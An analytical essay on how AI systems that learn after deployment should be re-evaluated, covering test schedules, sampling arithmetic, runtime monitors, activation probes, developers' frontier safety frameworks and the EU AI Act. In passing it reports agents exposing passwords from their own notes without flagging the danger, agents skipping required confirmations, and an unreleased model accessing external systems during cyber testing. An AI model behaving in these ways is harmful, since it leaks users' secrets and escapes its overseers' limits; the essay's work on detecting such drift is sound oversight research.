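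Al-Tawaha and colleagues provide some evidence for scheduling reassessments by experience. Besides their office simulations, they tested two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which let an agent use a developer's files and passwords. In a typical case, the agent had earlier written itself a note on running a routine health check, and following the note exposed a password. The researchers surrounded such notes with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated conversation from earlier work. The agents exposed passwords more often as this material grew, and none ever pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4 did so in at most 10% of cases (2 of 20) on OpenClaw and up to 30% (6 of 20) on SecLaw. These counts are small, but exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and platform.

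A count of sessions doesn't show what the sessions were about. An assistant might learn to write exploits from one conversation about network attacks, but probably not from two hundred about invoices. Developers could count sessions on sensitive subjects separately, but they would need software to classify each session.

Counting updates works best when one set of weights serves all users, as with Cursor's Composer. *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system that updates continually must also be evaluated continually. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive for that. In one of the slides' hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

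### Alarms based on measured change

A developer can save most of the expense of repeated testing by testing only when something has changed. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating audits as a statistical problem, in which auditors set limits on a system's behaviour and keep estimating whether the system has crossed them. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method by Schirmer and colleagues in which a monitor receives a safety signal at each step and raises an alarm when the signals indicate that risk has passed a threshold.

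Suppose an assistant refused 90% of a set of harmful requests at release. The developer regularly tests a frozen copy of it on 100 new requests of the same kind, and runs a full evaluation if it refuses 80 or fewer. If the true refusal rate has fallen to 75%, this check will detect the drop about nine times in ten. If the rate is still 90%, the check will raise a false alarm about once in 500 times, or about 20 times a day across 10,000 copies checked daily.

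More ambitious monitors operate during real use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that examines the user's request and the memories the system has retrieved for it, and predicts whether the answer will cause a violation. If it predicts one, the software can remove the suspect memories, answer without any memory or send the request for checking. The monitor caught 97% of violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in a simulated university office. However, judging by the published scores, roughly half of its alarms were false, somewhat fewer in the practice and more in the office. The share of false alarms will be higher if violations are rarer in ordinary use than in these tests.

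Any such alarm depends on someone choosing the right thing to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it mention goblins more often. That change was harmless, but a monitor that tracks refusals would not have detected it and might also miss a change that mattered. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly warns that monitors comparing predictions with events don't reveal the cause of a large mismatch, and that a system may be unsafe even when the mismatch is small.

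Correct answers can also change while a system is in use, which makes old test scores hard to interpret. Chan suggests *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. An assistant should likewise refuse a request for malware whether it comes in English or French. A system that had become equally permissive in both languages would pass, so the method can't replace comparing the system with its release snapshot.

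The three schedules work better together. A developer could test the system after it has gained a fixed amount of experience, test it sooner if an alarm goes off, and set a deadline for the next test in case the experience counter or the alarm fails.

### How long a crossing goes unseen

If tests take place every 90 days, a system that crosses a safety limit just after a test goes unnoticed for almost 90 days. The average delay is 45 days if a crossing is equally likely on any day. The time evaluators need to run the test and decide what to do adds to this delay.

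This assumes that the first test after the crossing detects it. Let T be the time between tests and p the chance that any one test detects the problem, independently of the others. The evaluators will miss it (1 − p)/p times on average, and each miss costs another interval:

$$\text{average delay} = \frac{T}{2} + T\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If tests are 90 days apart (T) and each has a 50% chance of detecting a problem (p), the average delay before detection is 45 + 90 = 135 days. Running the same test every 30 days cuts the delay to 45 days, which matches a perfect test every 90 days. A developer who can't test often may gain as much by making each test more reliable. The formula underestimates the delay if the test has a blind spot, because repeating the test will miss the same problem.

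The same arithmetic applies to schedules based on experience. If someone tests after every 200 interactions, a crossing goes undetected for an average of 100 interactions. That is 20 days for the person who asks five questions a day, and a little over an hour for the agent that handles 2,000 requests a day.

### What a sample of 300 stores can establish

An assistant with ten million private stores has too many to test individually. Suppose evaluators draw 300 at random, test a copy of each, and find no dangerous capability. If a share q of all the stores were dangerous, the chance of drawing 300 safe ones would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the stores are dangerous, which could still mean about 100,000 dangerous stores.

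Larger samples lower the limit slowly. To lower it to 1,000 dangerous stores, the evaluators would need a clean sample of about 30,000 stores. If the test recognised only half of the dangerous stores, the limit for the original sample would double to 200,000.

Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare users with unusual skills. If 1% of the users test computer security for a living, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, and one sample in 20 will include none. The evaluators could draw a second sample of 300 from this group alone. If they found no dangerous stores in it, at most about 1,000 of the group's 100,000 stores could be dangerous (with the same 95% confidence). They would have to identify the group from its usage, however, so the second sample would exclude a criminal who had avoided looking like a security tester.

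A small sample can also miss losses concentrated in a few copies. In Lin and colleagues' market study, the worst tenth of cases accounted for almost nine tenths of what SkillOpt lost after unrelated learning. An evaluator who drew ten cases would have had about a one in three chance of missing that tenth entirely.

Sampling doesn't reliably catch individual copies either. The average delay of 45 days applies to a system that someone tests every quarter. If a developer samples 300 of ten million stores each quarter, a given store will be tested about once every 8,000 years on average. A developer can use sampling to learn whether dangerous stores are common, but needs an alarm that covers every copy to find a particular one.

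Pooling the samples can also mislead. Four clean quarterly samples contain 1,200 stores, which would lower the limit to about 25,000 if the share of dangerous stores had stayed the same all year. But in a learning system the share may be rising, in which case only the latest sample reflects the current share.

### Private memories

To test a copy of someone's assistant, evaluators have to copy its stored memories of that person, which may include medical questions or a company's plans. Rao and colleagues report that companies often can't legally share activity logs without consent, and that the times and details of activity in a log may identify a user even if the log contains no names.

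The developer could run the tests automatically on its own servers and release only the scores. This protects the users fairly well, but an outside evaluator would have to trust the developer's software and could not find out why a copy had failed. Like the store, the replies need protection, because an assistant that writes an exploit may include the names of its user's servers in it.

Asking for consent creates a different problem, because people who misuse their assistants have the most reason to refuse. If 5% of ten million users refuse, the sample excludes their 500,000 memory stores. A developer could avoid this by making occasional automated tests a condition of using the memory feature, but everyone else would lose some privacy.

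### Shared stores

With a shared store, evaluators don't need a sample, but a dangerous change reaches everybody at once. If the store crosses a limit and nobody notices for 45 days, ten million users have a dangerous assistant for a total of 450 million user-days, compared with 45 user-days for one private store. The developer therefore has good reason to test each batch of new notes before any user's assistant can read it.

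Shared stores, unlike private ones, can leak one user's information to another, so they also need to be tested for this. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends restricting what each role can read. Evaluators can check these restrictions by saving an invented secret from one account and trying to obtain it from another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a goal or persona may also spread through shared memory. It's therefore worth comparing how several copies of a system behave after reading the same notes.

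### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Their report covers deployed AI in general and does not recommend a schedule. It documents the difficulties that developers, evaluators and government staff described, several of which would hinder the procedure above.

Participants were unsure what baseline to compare a deployed system with and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One said it was unclear what the plan is when monitoring finds an anomaly. Logs are often scattered across a company's infrastructure, and long agent tasks are expensive to monitor. Participants also asked whether tests should run on a schedule, in response to events, or "maybe both". The report also quotes a paper's questions about what should trigger a re-evaluation and when a developer may stop.

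Outside evaluators face the greatest difficulties. One participant said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events", and others said that outsiders can see little of a system's data and components. The report cites an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. For a learning system, the equivalent evidence is the store and the record of what the system experienced. An outsider who can only ask the assistant questions might see that it has changed but be unable to find out why.

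Systems with openly available weights are even harder to reassess. Anyone can run and modify a copy, and the developer can't take that copy back. Only the person or company running the copy can test it with its accumulated memory or roll it back.

### Tracking internal features across updates

In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez proposes checking a model's refusal features after each batch of updates. He calls this "differential interpretability" because it would compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Existing methods for mapping a model's internals rely on the model staying fixed. The new methods would have to be automatic, because otherwise the repeated checks would take too many resources.

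A simpler tool is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers record the activations h for requests the model refuses and requests it accepts, then fit numbers v and b so that the score

$$s = v \cdot h + b$$

is high for the first group and low for the second. The probe costs little to run because the model computes h anyway. Chan reports that probes perform about as well as language models that classify text, at a fraction of the cost, and *CENTRY* describes a related method, PlugGuard, which monitors a model's internal states for risk while it writes. But Chan also notes that probes had not yet been applied to continual learning and probably would not be enough by themselves.

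A probe can become inaccurate when the model's weights change. Suppose the average score on known malware requests falls from 3 to 1 after an update. The model may have become less inclined to refuse, or it may now represent refusal by a different pattern of activations, which the old v doesn't detect. The opposite error is more dangerous. The old pattern could survive while later parts of the model stop using it, so the score would stay high even though the model refuses less often. Developers would therefore have to check the probe against actual refusals from time to time, and refit it when the two disagree.

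Probes should be more dependable in an assistant that learns only by keeping notes, because the weights that turn text into activations don't change. But unfamiliar notes can produce activations unlike those used to fit the probe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem by reading the retrieved text itself, and they tested it at many stages as the memory grew. Their results are therefore better evidence about learning systems than results from a probe tested on a fixed model, though the monitor wouldn't detect a change in the weights.

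## What developers' safety frameworks require when a system learns after release

Retesting a learning system every few weeks is expensive, so a developer may do little of it unless a rule requires it. Most existing rules are the developers' own. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for keeping severe risks from its most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They typically provide for evaluation during training, before deployment and after deployment. The frameworks began as voluntary, but some laws now require a developer to publish one.

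These plans deal only with the worst outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic handles lesser harms through its usage policy and other work. The scaling policy therefore excludes much of the drift that researchers have measured. It would cover an assistant that gradually became able to help with a biological weapon, but not an agent that learned to hand out unreasonable refunds.

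### Models, systems and stores

Anthropic's policy describes its capability thresholds in terms of "AI systems", but its reporting rules refer to models. One threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", which sounds like a deployed agent with all its tools. Under the reporting rules, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that covers "all publicly deployed models" and the riskiest internal ones, with evaluation results for each.

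An assistant with six months of notes still runs on the model that Anthropic released. Anthropic could apparently satisfy the reporting rule by retesting that model without any notes, even if some copies had crossed a threshold with the notes they had accumulated.

Other developers also write mainly about models. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is about the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026), evaluation focuses on "individual model behaviors". xAI sorts these into abuse potential (such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards), concerning propensities (such as deceiving the user) and dual-use capabilities (such as hacking). These categories cover drift in both capabilities and propensities, as long as evaluators test the system people are using.

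OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a little easier to apply to capabilities gained after release, because its stated purpose is to track "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". A capability that an assistant gains from its store could be one of these. The text may soon change, because OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

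### What brings a new assessment

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The second document has the more specific rules on timing, and the table gives them as summarised in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The middle column lists what the developers have committed to or done, and the last column is an interpretation.

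| Developer | What leads to a new assessment | How it could apply to learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Risk Report every 3–6 months, and a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model | A report could include tests with a full store, and a retrained model could count as a more capable one |
| OpenAI | A decision at least every six months on whether to update the report on each of its most capable models, and a revision if post-training changes capabilities or new integrations increase risk | Retraining on live use would fit, while a growing memory would fit only if it counted as an integration |
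| Google DeepMind | Protocols to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" | The lifecycle could include months of use |
| Meta | In practice, separate reports for a version with a new scaffold and for a point release | An agent's changes to its own scaffold could get the same treatment |

The phrase about the lifecycle comes from Google DeepMind's overview page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The phrase alone doesn't make clear whether a user's accumulated notes are part of the model. Someone at the company has to decide, and the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* mainly criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

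The rules on Risk Reports and governance in Anthropic's policy include nothing specific about whether more memory, new skills or a self-edited scaffold would require a new assessment. The closest rule covers safeguards described in a Risk Report. Anthropic undertakes to keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy changes, and to make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. It seems a stretch to read this as requiring Anthropic to report when memories erode a model's trained refusals, even if those refusals count as a safeguard, because the rule is about what the company does and the erosion would happen without any action by the company.

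Weight updates during use fit the texts better. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than all models whose risks it has publicly analysed for the threat in question. Suppose Anthropic retrained a public model on users' reactions every day and each version was slightly better than the one before. No daily step would be significant, but the steps would add up until one version was significantly more capable than the models Anthropic had analysed, which would trigger the rule. Anthropic would still have to measure capability often enough to notice. The rule also applies only when Anthropic deploys a model, which happens with every centrally retrained version but not when a user's assistant saves a note.

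Blockport's summary suggests that OpenAI's rule is broader, since it applies whenever post-training changes a model's capabilities. Post-training usually means the training a developer does after the model has learned to predict text. If a general assistant were trained the way Cursor trains Composer, with reinforcement learning on live users, that would count as post-training. "New integrations" probably means connections to other software. A user who links an assistant's memory to an email account is adding an integration in some sense, but OpenAI presumably wrote the rule for integrations it adds for everyone.

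### New reports for a new scaffold

Meta has assessed a change to the scaffold separately from a change to the model. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta announced version 2 in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which also covered the safety report for the company's new model, Muse Spark.

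Meta later built Muse Spark Contemplating on the same foundation, adding software that coordinates several agents while they work on an answer. Meta evaluated this version in all three areas again, even though the weights may have stayed largely the same. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the extra reasoning and coordination did not change the risk levels.

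The next version did reach the "high risk" threshold before mitigation, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026), though it stayed at "moderate or lower" for loss of control. Meta released it after concluding that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower in every area. A minor version update thus moved a model into a higher risk category, which is a reason not to assume that small updates are harmless.

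These two reports are useful precedents because they show that a developer can include orchestration software in what it assesses. But Meta made both changes itself and released each as a named version, so there was an obvious time to run the tests. There would be no such time if an agent wrote similar software for itself in March and improved it in April, or if a memory store filled up gradually. To assess a memory store in the same way, Meta would have to test the model with memories from months of realistic use, as well as with an empty store.

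Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers many models together and bases its argument on numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that the expected harm from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations, is low.

A bad note in a memory store could cause context-dependent misalignment, because the note is part of the model's context. Liang and colleagues' agents, for example, skipped necessary confirmations mainly when the wrong note was loaded. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also warns that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly "with scale", meaning from one model to a bigger one. Change through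 accumulated experience would be a separate limitation.

### Do periodic reports and safety margins cover gradual change?

A developer could reply that learning needs no special rule. Memory changes a system slowly, and the developer publishes a new report every few months. The developer also leaves a margin between what a model can do at release and what would be dangerous, so a system can drift for a while without reaching a threshold. If it drifts too far, the next report will show this before the margin is used up. Some safeguards also operate outside the model. Anthropic's protections against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content, and these don't become more permissive because an assistant has saved a note that its user is a professional.

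This argument has some merit. The general gains from memory have mostly been small, so I expect it to hold for the great majority of users. The part about external classifiers seems to me the strongest, although classifiers protect only in the subjects they cover.

Periodic reports offer less protection than they appear to. Anthropic's reports may be six months apart, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a system crossed a threshold just after one report's cut-off date, the crossing might go unreported for about seven months. That delay would be tolerable for slow drift. A bigger problem is that testing might never detect the crossing, because a model tested with an empty store gives much the same results every time.

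The safety margin has to be larger than any drift that could occur before the next effective test:

$$\text{threshold} - \text{score at the last test} > \text{largest gain before the next test}$$

In the earlier example, every copy started with a margin of 30 points. That was ample for the billing clerks' copies, but the average security tester's copy used it up within six months. A margin that is safe for the average user can be too small for the users whose experience is most relevant to the danger. Installed skills can also use up a margin in a day.

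Developers also can't measure their safety margins well. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin measured in training scale. In the October 2024 entry of its policy history, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Margins are even harder to measure for a system that keeps learning. Saving a note involves no training, so a buffer measured in training scale wouldn't shrink when the assistant learned something dangerous.

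The same update extended the time between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had completed its most recent tests three days late, and it preferred a longer interval to rushed tests that failed to draw out a model's abilities. The longer interval is reasonable for a frozen model, whose abilities don't change while evaluators prepare, but a learning system needs a larger safety margin to allow for changes between tests.

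Some margins have since disappeared. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November the company's share prospectus changed from "may imminently meet" to "has met" for its threshold of greatly accelerated AI development. The claim needs some caution, because the Swedish article was written by AI under a human editor and relies on the research-administration organisation CASRAI. If it is right, the safety argument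 in that domain now rests on safeguards rather than on distance from the threshold.

The best case therefore depends on whether developers run the periodic tests on systems with realistic stores, which the texts don't specify. If they do, reports every three to six months could catch a good deal of slow drift. Anthropic could add such tests without changing its policy, since its Risk Reports may include any evidence that bears on the level of risk. A clearer commitment would require developers to test the store, the skills and the scaffold, and would limit how much these may change before the next test.

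### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal comes closer to a rule for a changing system, because it would require a *safety case* before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

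The proposal followed a summer in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work on monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process". The concern is that a model can do damage during training inside the company, before anyone has considered releasing it.

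Two parts of the reasoning also apply to learning in use. A training run keeps changing the weights, so a test of the model at the start becomes less informative as the run goes on. The model also acts while it is still learning, so waiting to test the final version may be too late. Both are true of Composer, which is trained on live customers. If a frontier developer trained a general assistant this way, its reinforcement learning run would continue after release, and it would be odd to require a safety case for the part of the run inside the company but not for the part that involves the public.

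Private memories are further from what OpenAI proposed. No weights change, there is no training run to stop, and nobody can write a separate argument for each of ten million stores. A safety case would instead have to cover the update rule and rest on assumptions the developer can check. For a coding assistant, one assumption might be that no copy's exploit-writing score rises more than ten points above its score at release. The argument would no longer apply to a copy that exceeded this limit. Today's frameworks have no equally definite trigger for a store that has grown too far.

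Anthropic's numbered claims already resemble a safety case. Part of the argument is that the specific processes used to train the covered models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, pervasive misalignment. That argument would not fully cover a model whose weights kept changing with use, because users would be supplying part of the training after Anthropic had finished examining it.

Some newer precautions are also designed for training that ends. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. At Composer's pace, a model would go through about 67 versions in that time, so no version would still be the latest when it was 14 days old.

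### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out three steps for slowing the development of frontier AI. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), only the first was a commitment, under which Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, such as METR, and give them a desk, an access badge and a laptop. OpenAI pledged to match this.

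Amodei's reason was that a company's own reports, however long, have a built-in weakness. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". GovAI, an AI governance research institute, had made a similar point about Anthropic's policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

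By the end of November, outside researchers from METR had done some of this work at Anthropic by reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) then proposed principles for legislation, which the AP reports include evaluators with "employee-like access" at AI companies. It is unclear how far OpenAI has carried out its own pledge.

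METR's review was about the speed of development, not what released assistants learn from their users, but an on-site evaluator could help study that too. Rao and colleagues heard about one-off outside evaluations, whereas an on-site evaluator could watch a series of updates, ask which version served which users, and choose the date of the next test without warning. Employee-like access might be enough to do this properly for centrally retrained weights.

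Giving an outside evaluator the same access as a company's employees might not be enough to examine private memories, because the company may limit its employees' access to users' conversations. The evaluator could ask for automated tests on sampled memory stores and inspect the test software, but the arrangement would have to include this.

Anthropic's policy also has a narrower outside check. At least one external reviewer must comment on a Risk Report if it covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete copy of the report, and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. If Techkoll's account of the prospectus is correct, the first condition may now be met.

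Reviewers have to judge whether the report contains "sufficient information to assess the identified risks". A reviewer who thought learning in use mattered could object to a report whose tests all began with an empty store. Anthropic would not have to run the missing tests, but it has promised not to restrict what reviewers publish, apart from confidential details, so the reviewer could tell readers that the tests were missing.

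## What AI laws require when a system learns after release

Anthropic's policy has no specific rule on whether a full memory store calls for a new assessment. The European Union's AI Act has a rule for products that keep learning, which lets a company avoid a new assessment by planning the changes in advance, but it covers only "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and medical devices. Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for, but these deal with learning less directly. Neither set of rules does much to address learning in an ordinary assistant with a memory.

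### Planned changes to high-risk systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes a *model*, such as a trained language model, from an *AI system*, which is a complete product with a model inside it. Under the Act's definition, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the Act can cover a product whether or not it keeps learning after release.

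Whether the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to a system depends on how it is used. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, while Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices and lifts. A provider must complete a *conformity assessment* before selling a high-risk system. This assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

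*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) examines when a provider has to repeat this assessment. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, although general EU product guidance lets the provider skip tests on anything the change didn't affect.

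Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA change plan. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. The exception covers changes to the system "and its performance", so it seems to apply whether the system learns through notes or weights.

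The provider chooses how much to plan for. A broad plan avoids later reassessments but requires more evidence at the start. It isn't clear whether the provider must describe the exact update rule or can just promise that accuracy will stay above some minimum. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on substantial modification among the European Commission's plans, but Schnurr was still waiting for it in June 2026.

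Article 15(4) of the Act also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence a system's later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to check whether it still complies. The Commission must publish guidance on this monitoring, with an optional template for providers, by 2 September 2027.

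None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so no court can have ruled on how they apply to a learning system. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The delay creates a further uncertainty. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on sale before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a learning system goes on sale a month before the deadline, and learning then changes its behaviour but not its "design", the provider might avoid the high-risk duties for years. The recital that explains the exemption doesn't mention learning.

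### General-purpose models after release

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Every provider must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved.

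A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for assessment along the "entire model lifecycle", including development after release. Signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or the number of people with access. A provider could also define trigger points by how much experience a system has gathered, though the code does not list this among its examples.

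Signatories must also review their safety framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One such reason is that a model has developed "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". This covers drift in either, whatever the cause. But the provider still has to notice the change, and the Code doesn't specify that tests must include a memory store filled with real or realistic entries.

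The Act itself doesn't define when further training creates a new model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to fill the gap, and they treat the original provider differently from everyone else:

| Who trains the model further | Legal result under the guidelines |
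|---|---|
| The original provider, or someone acting for it | It remains the same model, however much it changes, and the provider's duties continue |
| Another company, using more than a third of the original training compute | The company generally becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to its modification |
| Another company, using less | The company generally does not become a provider |

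The first row comes from Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the final guidelines. If Cursor's Composer were a general-purpose model that Cursor had built from scratch, its hundreds of versions a year would legally be one model. This avoids a lot of paperwork, but the provider still has duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that these run from the start of initial training through every later modification, so the provider has to keep its documentation up to date. Treating the versions as one model also means that a new release doesn't automatically trigger a full assessment. That depends on the provider noticing that its earlier conclusions no longer hold.

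It is less clear whether training after release counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold. Recital 111 of the Act includes the compute that a provider uses to improve a model "prior to deployment", which seems to exclude later training. But the guidelines' idea of a single continuing lifecycle suggests that later training counts. A provider that released a model just below the threshold and then trained it on users' conversations would need to know which reading is correct.

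### Whether a store is part of the model

Adding to a system's saved notes or skill library probably doesn't change the "model" in the legal sense, because these are stored outside the weights and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. If saved notes created new models, every customer with a long chat history might have their own model, and nobody seems to propose that.

The store can still affect the provider's duties. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not systems, but it includes the system architecture and other software in the risk assessment, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them, because a model's effects depend on what surrounds it. OpenAI and Anthropic can easily foresee that their models will run with memory, because they built the memory features. There is a good argument that a risk assessment based only on empty stores is incomplete, although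 no regulator seems to have endorsed it publicly.

The high-risk rules don't apply to most assistants. A general assistant has no conformity assessment that describes its intended purpose, so there is no approved starting point from which to measure a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a company whose personnel staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise CVs, and some of them start using it to compare candidates. At some point this may become a high-risk use, which could make their employer the provider of a high-risk system. That point is hard to identify because nobody decided to build a recruitment tool. Memory would make it even harder to identify, since the assistant could gradually learn which candidates the company prefers.

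Agents raise a similar problem, because an agent with access to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work as a step towards some other goal. Schnurr thinks the Act is poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, and asks the Commission to clarify who would be responsible.

### A hospital assistant that keeps notes

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an assistant, built on another developer's general-purpose model, that reads patients' records and warns doctors which patients may deteriorate overnight. Doctors mark false alarms and missed cases, and each week the assistant turns these corrections into notes that it stores. Assume that EU law on medical devices requires an outside body to assess the product, which makes it high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*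 (2026) reports that the Commission interprets this test broadly in its draft, so the test may cover more products than companies had assumed.

The vendor can plan for weekly learning. In its technical documentation, it might allow notes about when to raise an alarm and promise that the assistant will always detect at least 85% of the patients who deteriorate. If the assistant detects 90% at release and loses 0.2 percentage points a week, it falls below 85% in week 26. From then on, the vendor can't rely on the exception for planned changes.

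The plan may also leave out an important change, such as the assistant getting worse for patients over 80 while still detecting 90% of cases overall. Schnurr gives uneven accuracy between groups as an example of a change that can affect compliance. He suggests that regulators periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though he acknowledges that this would increase the burden on providers.

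Article 15(4) would require the vendor to address a less obvious problem. When the assistant raises an alarm, doctors treat the patient, and many of these patients recover. If the assistant records these recoveries as false alarms, it will learn to stop warning about the patients its warnings helped. The vendor could prevent this by recording which patients received treatment after an alarm and not counting their recoveries as mistakes.

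The assistant's purpose may drift too. Doctors might start asking it which patients can safely go home, and it might save notes about this. If the original assessment covered only overnight warnings, this could be a change of purpose. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. In this case, the vendor designed the update rule, the doctors supplied the corrections and the assistant wrote the notes. The Act does not make clear which of them modified the system.

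Even a change that stays within the plan can cause problems in other systems. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm levels on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. The risk scores now have a different meaning, so the other systems receive inputs unlike those they were tested on. The ward alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed them. An assistant that learned weekly could cause a shift like this each time it updated.

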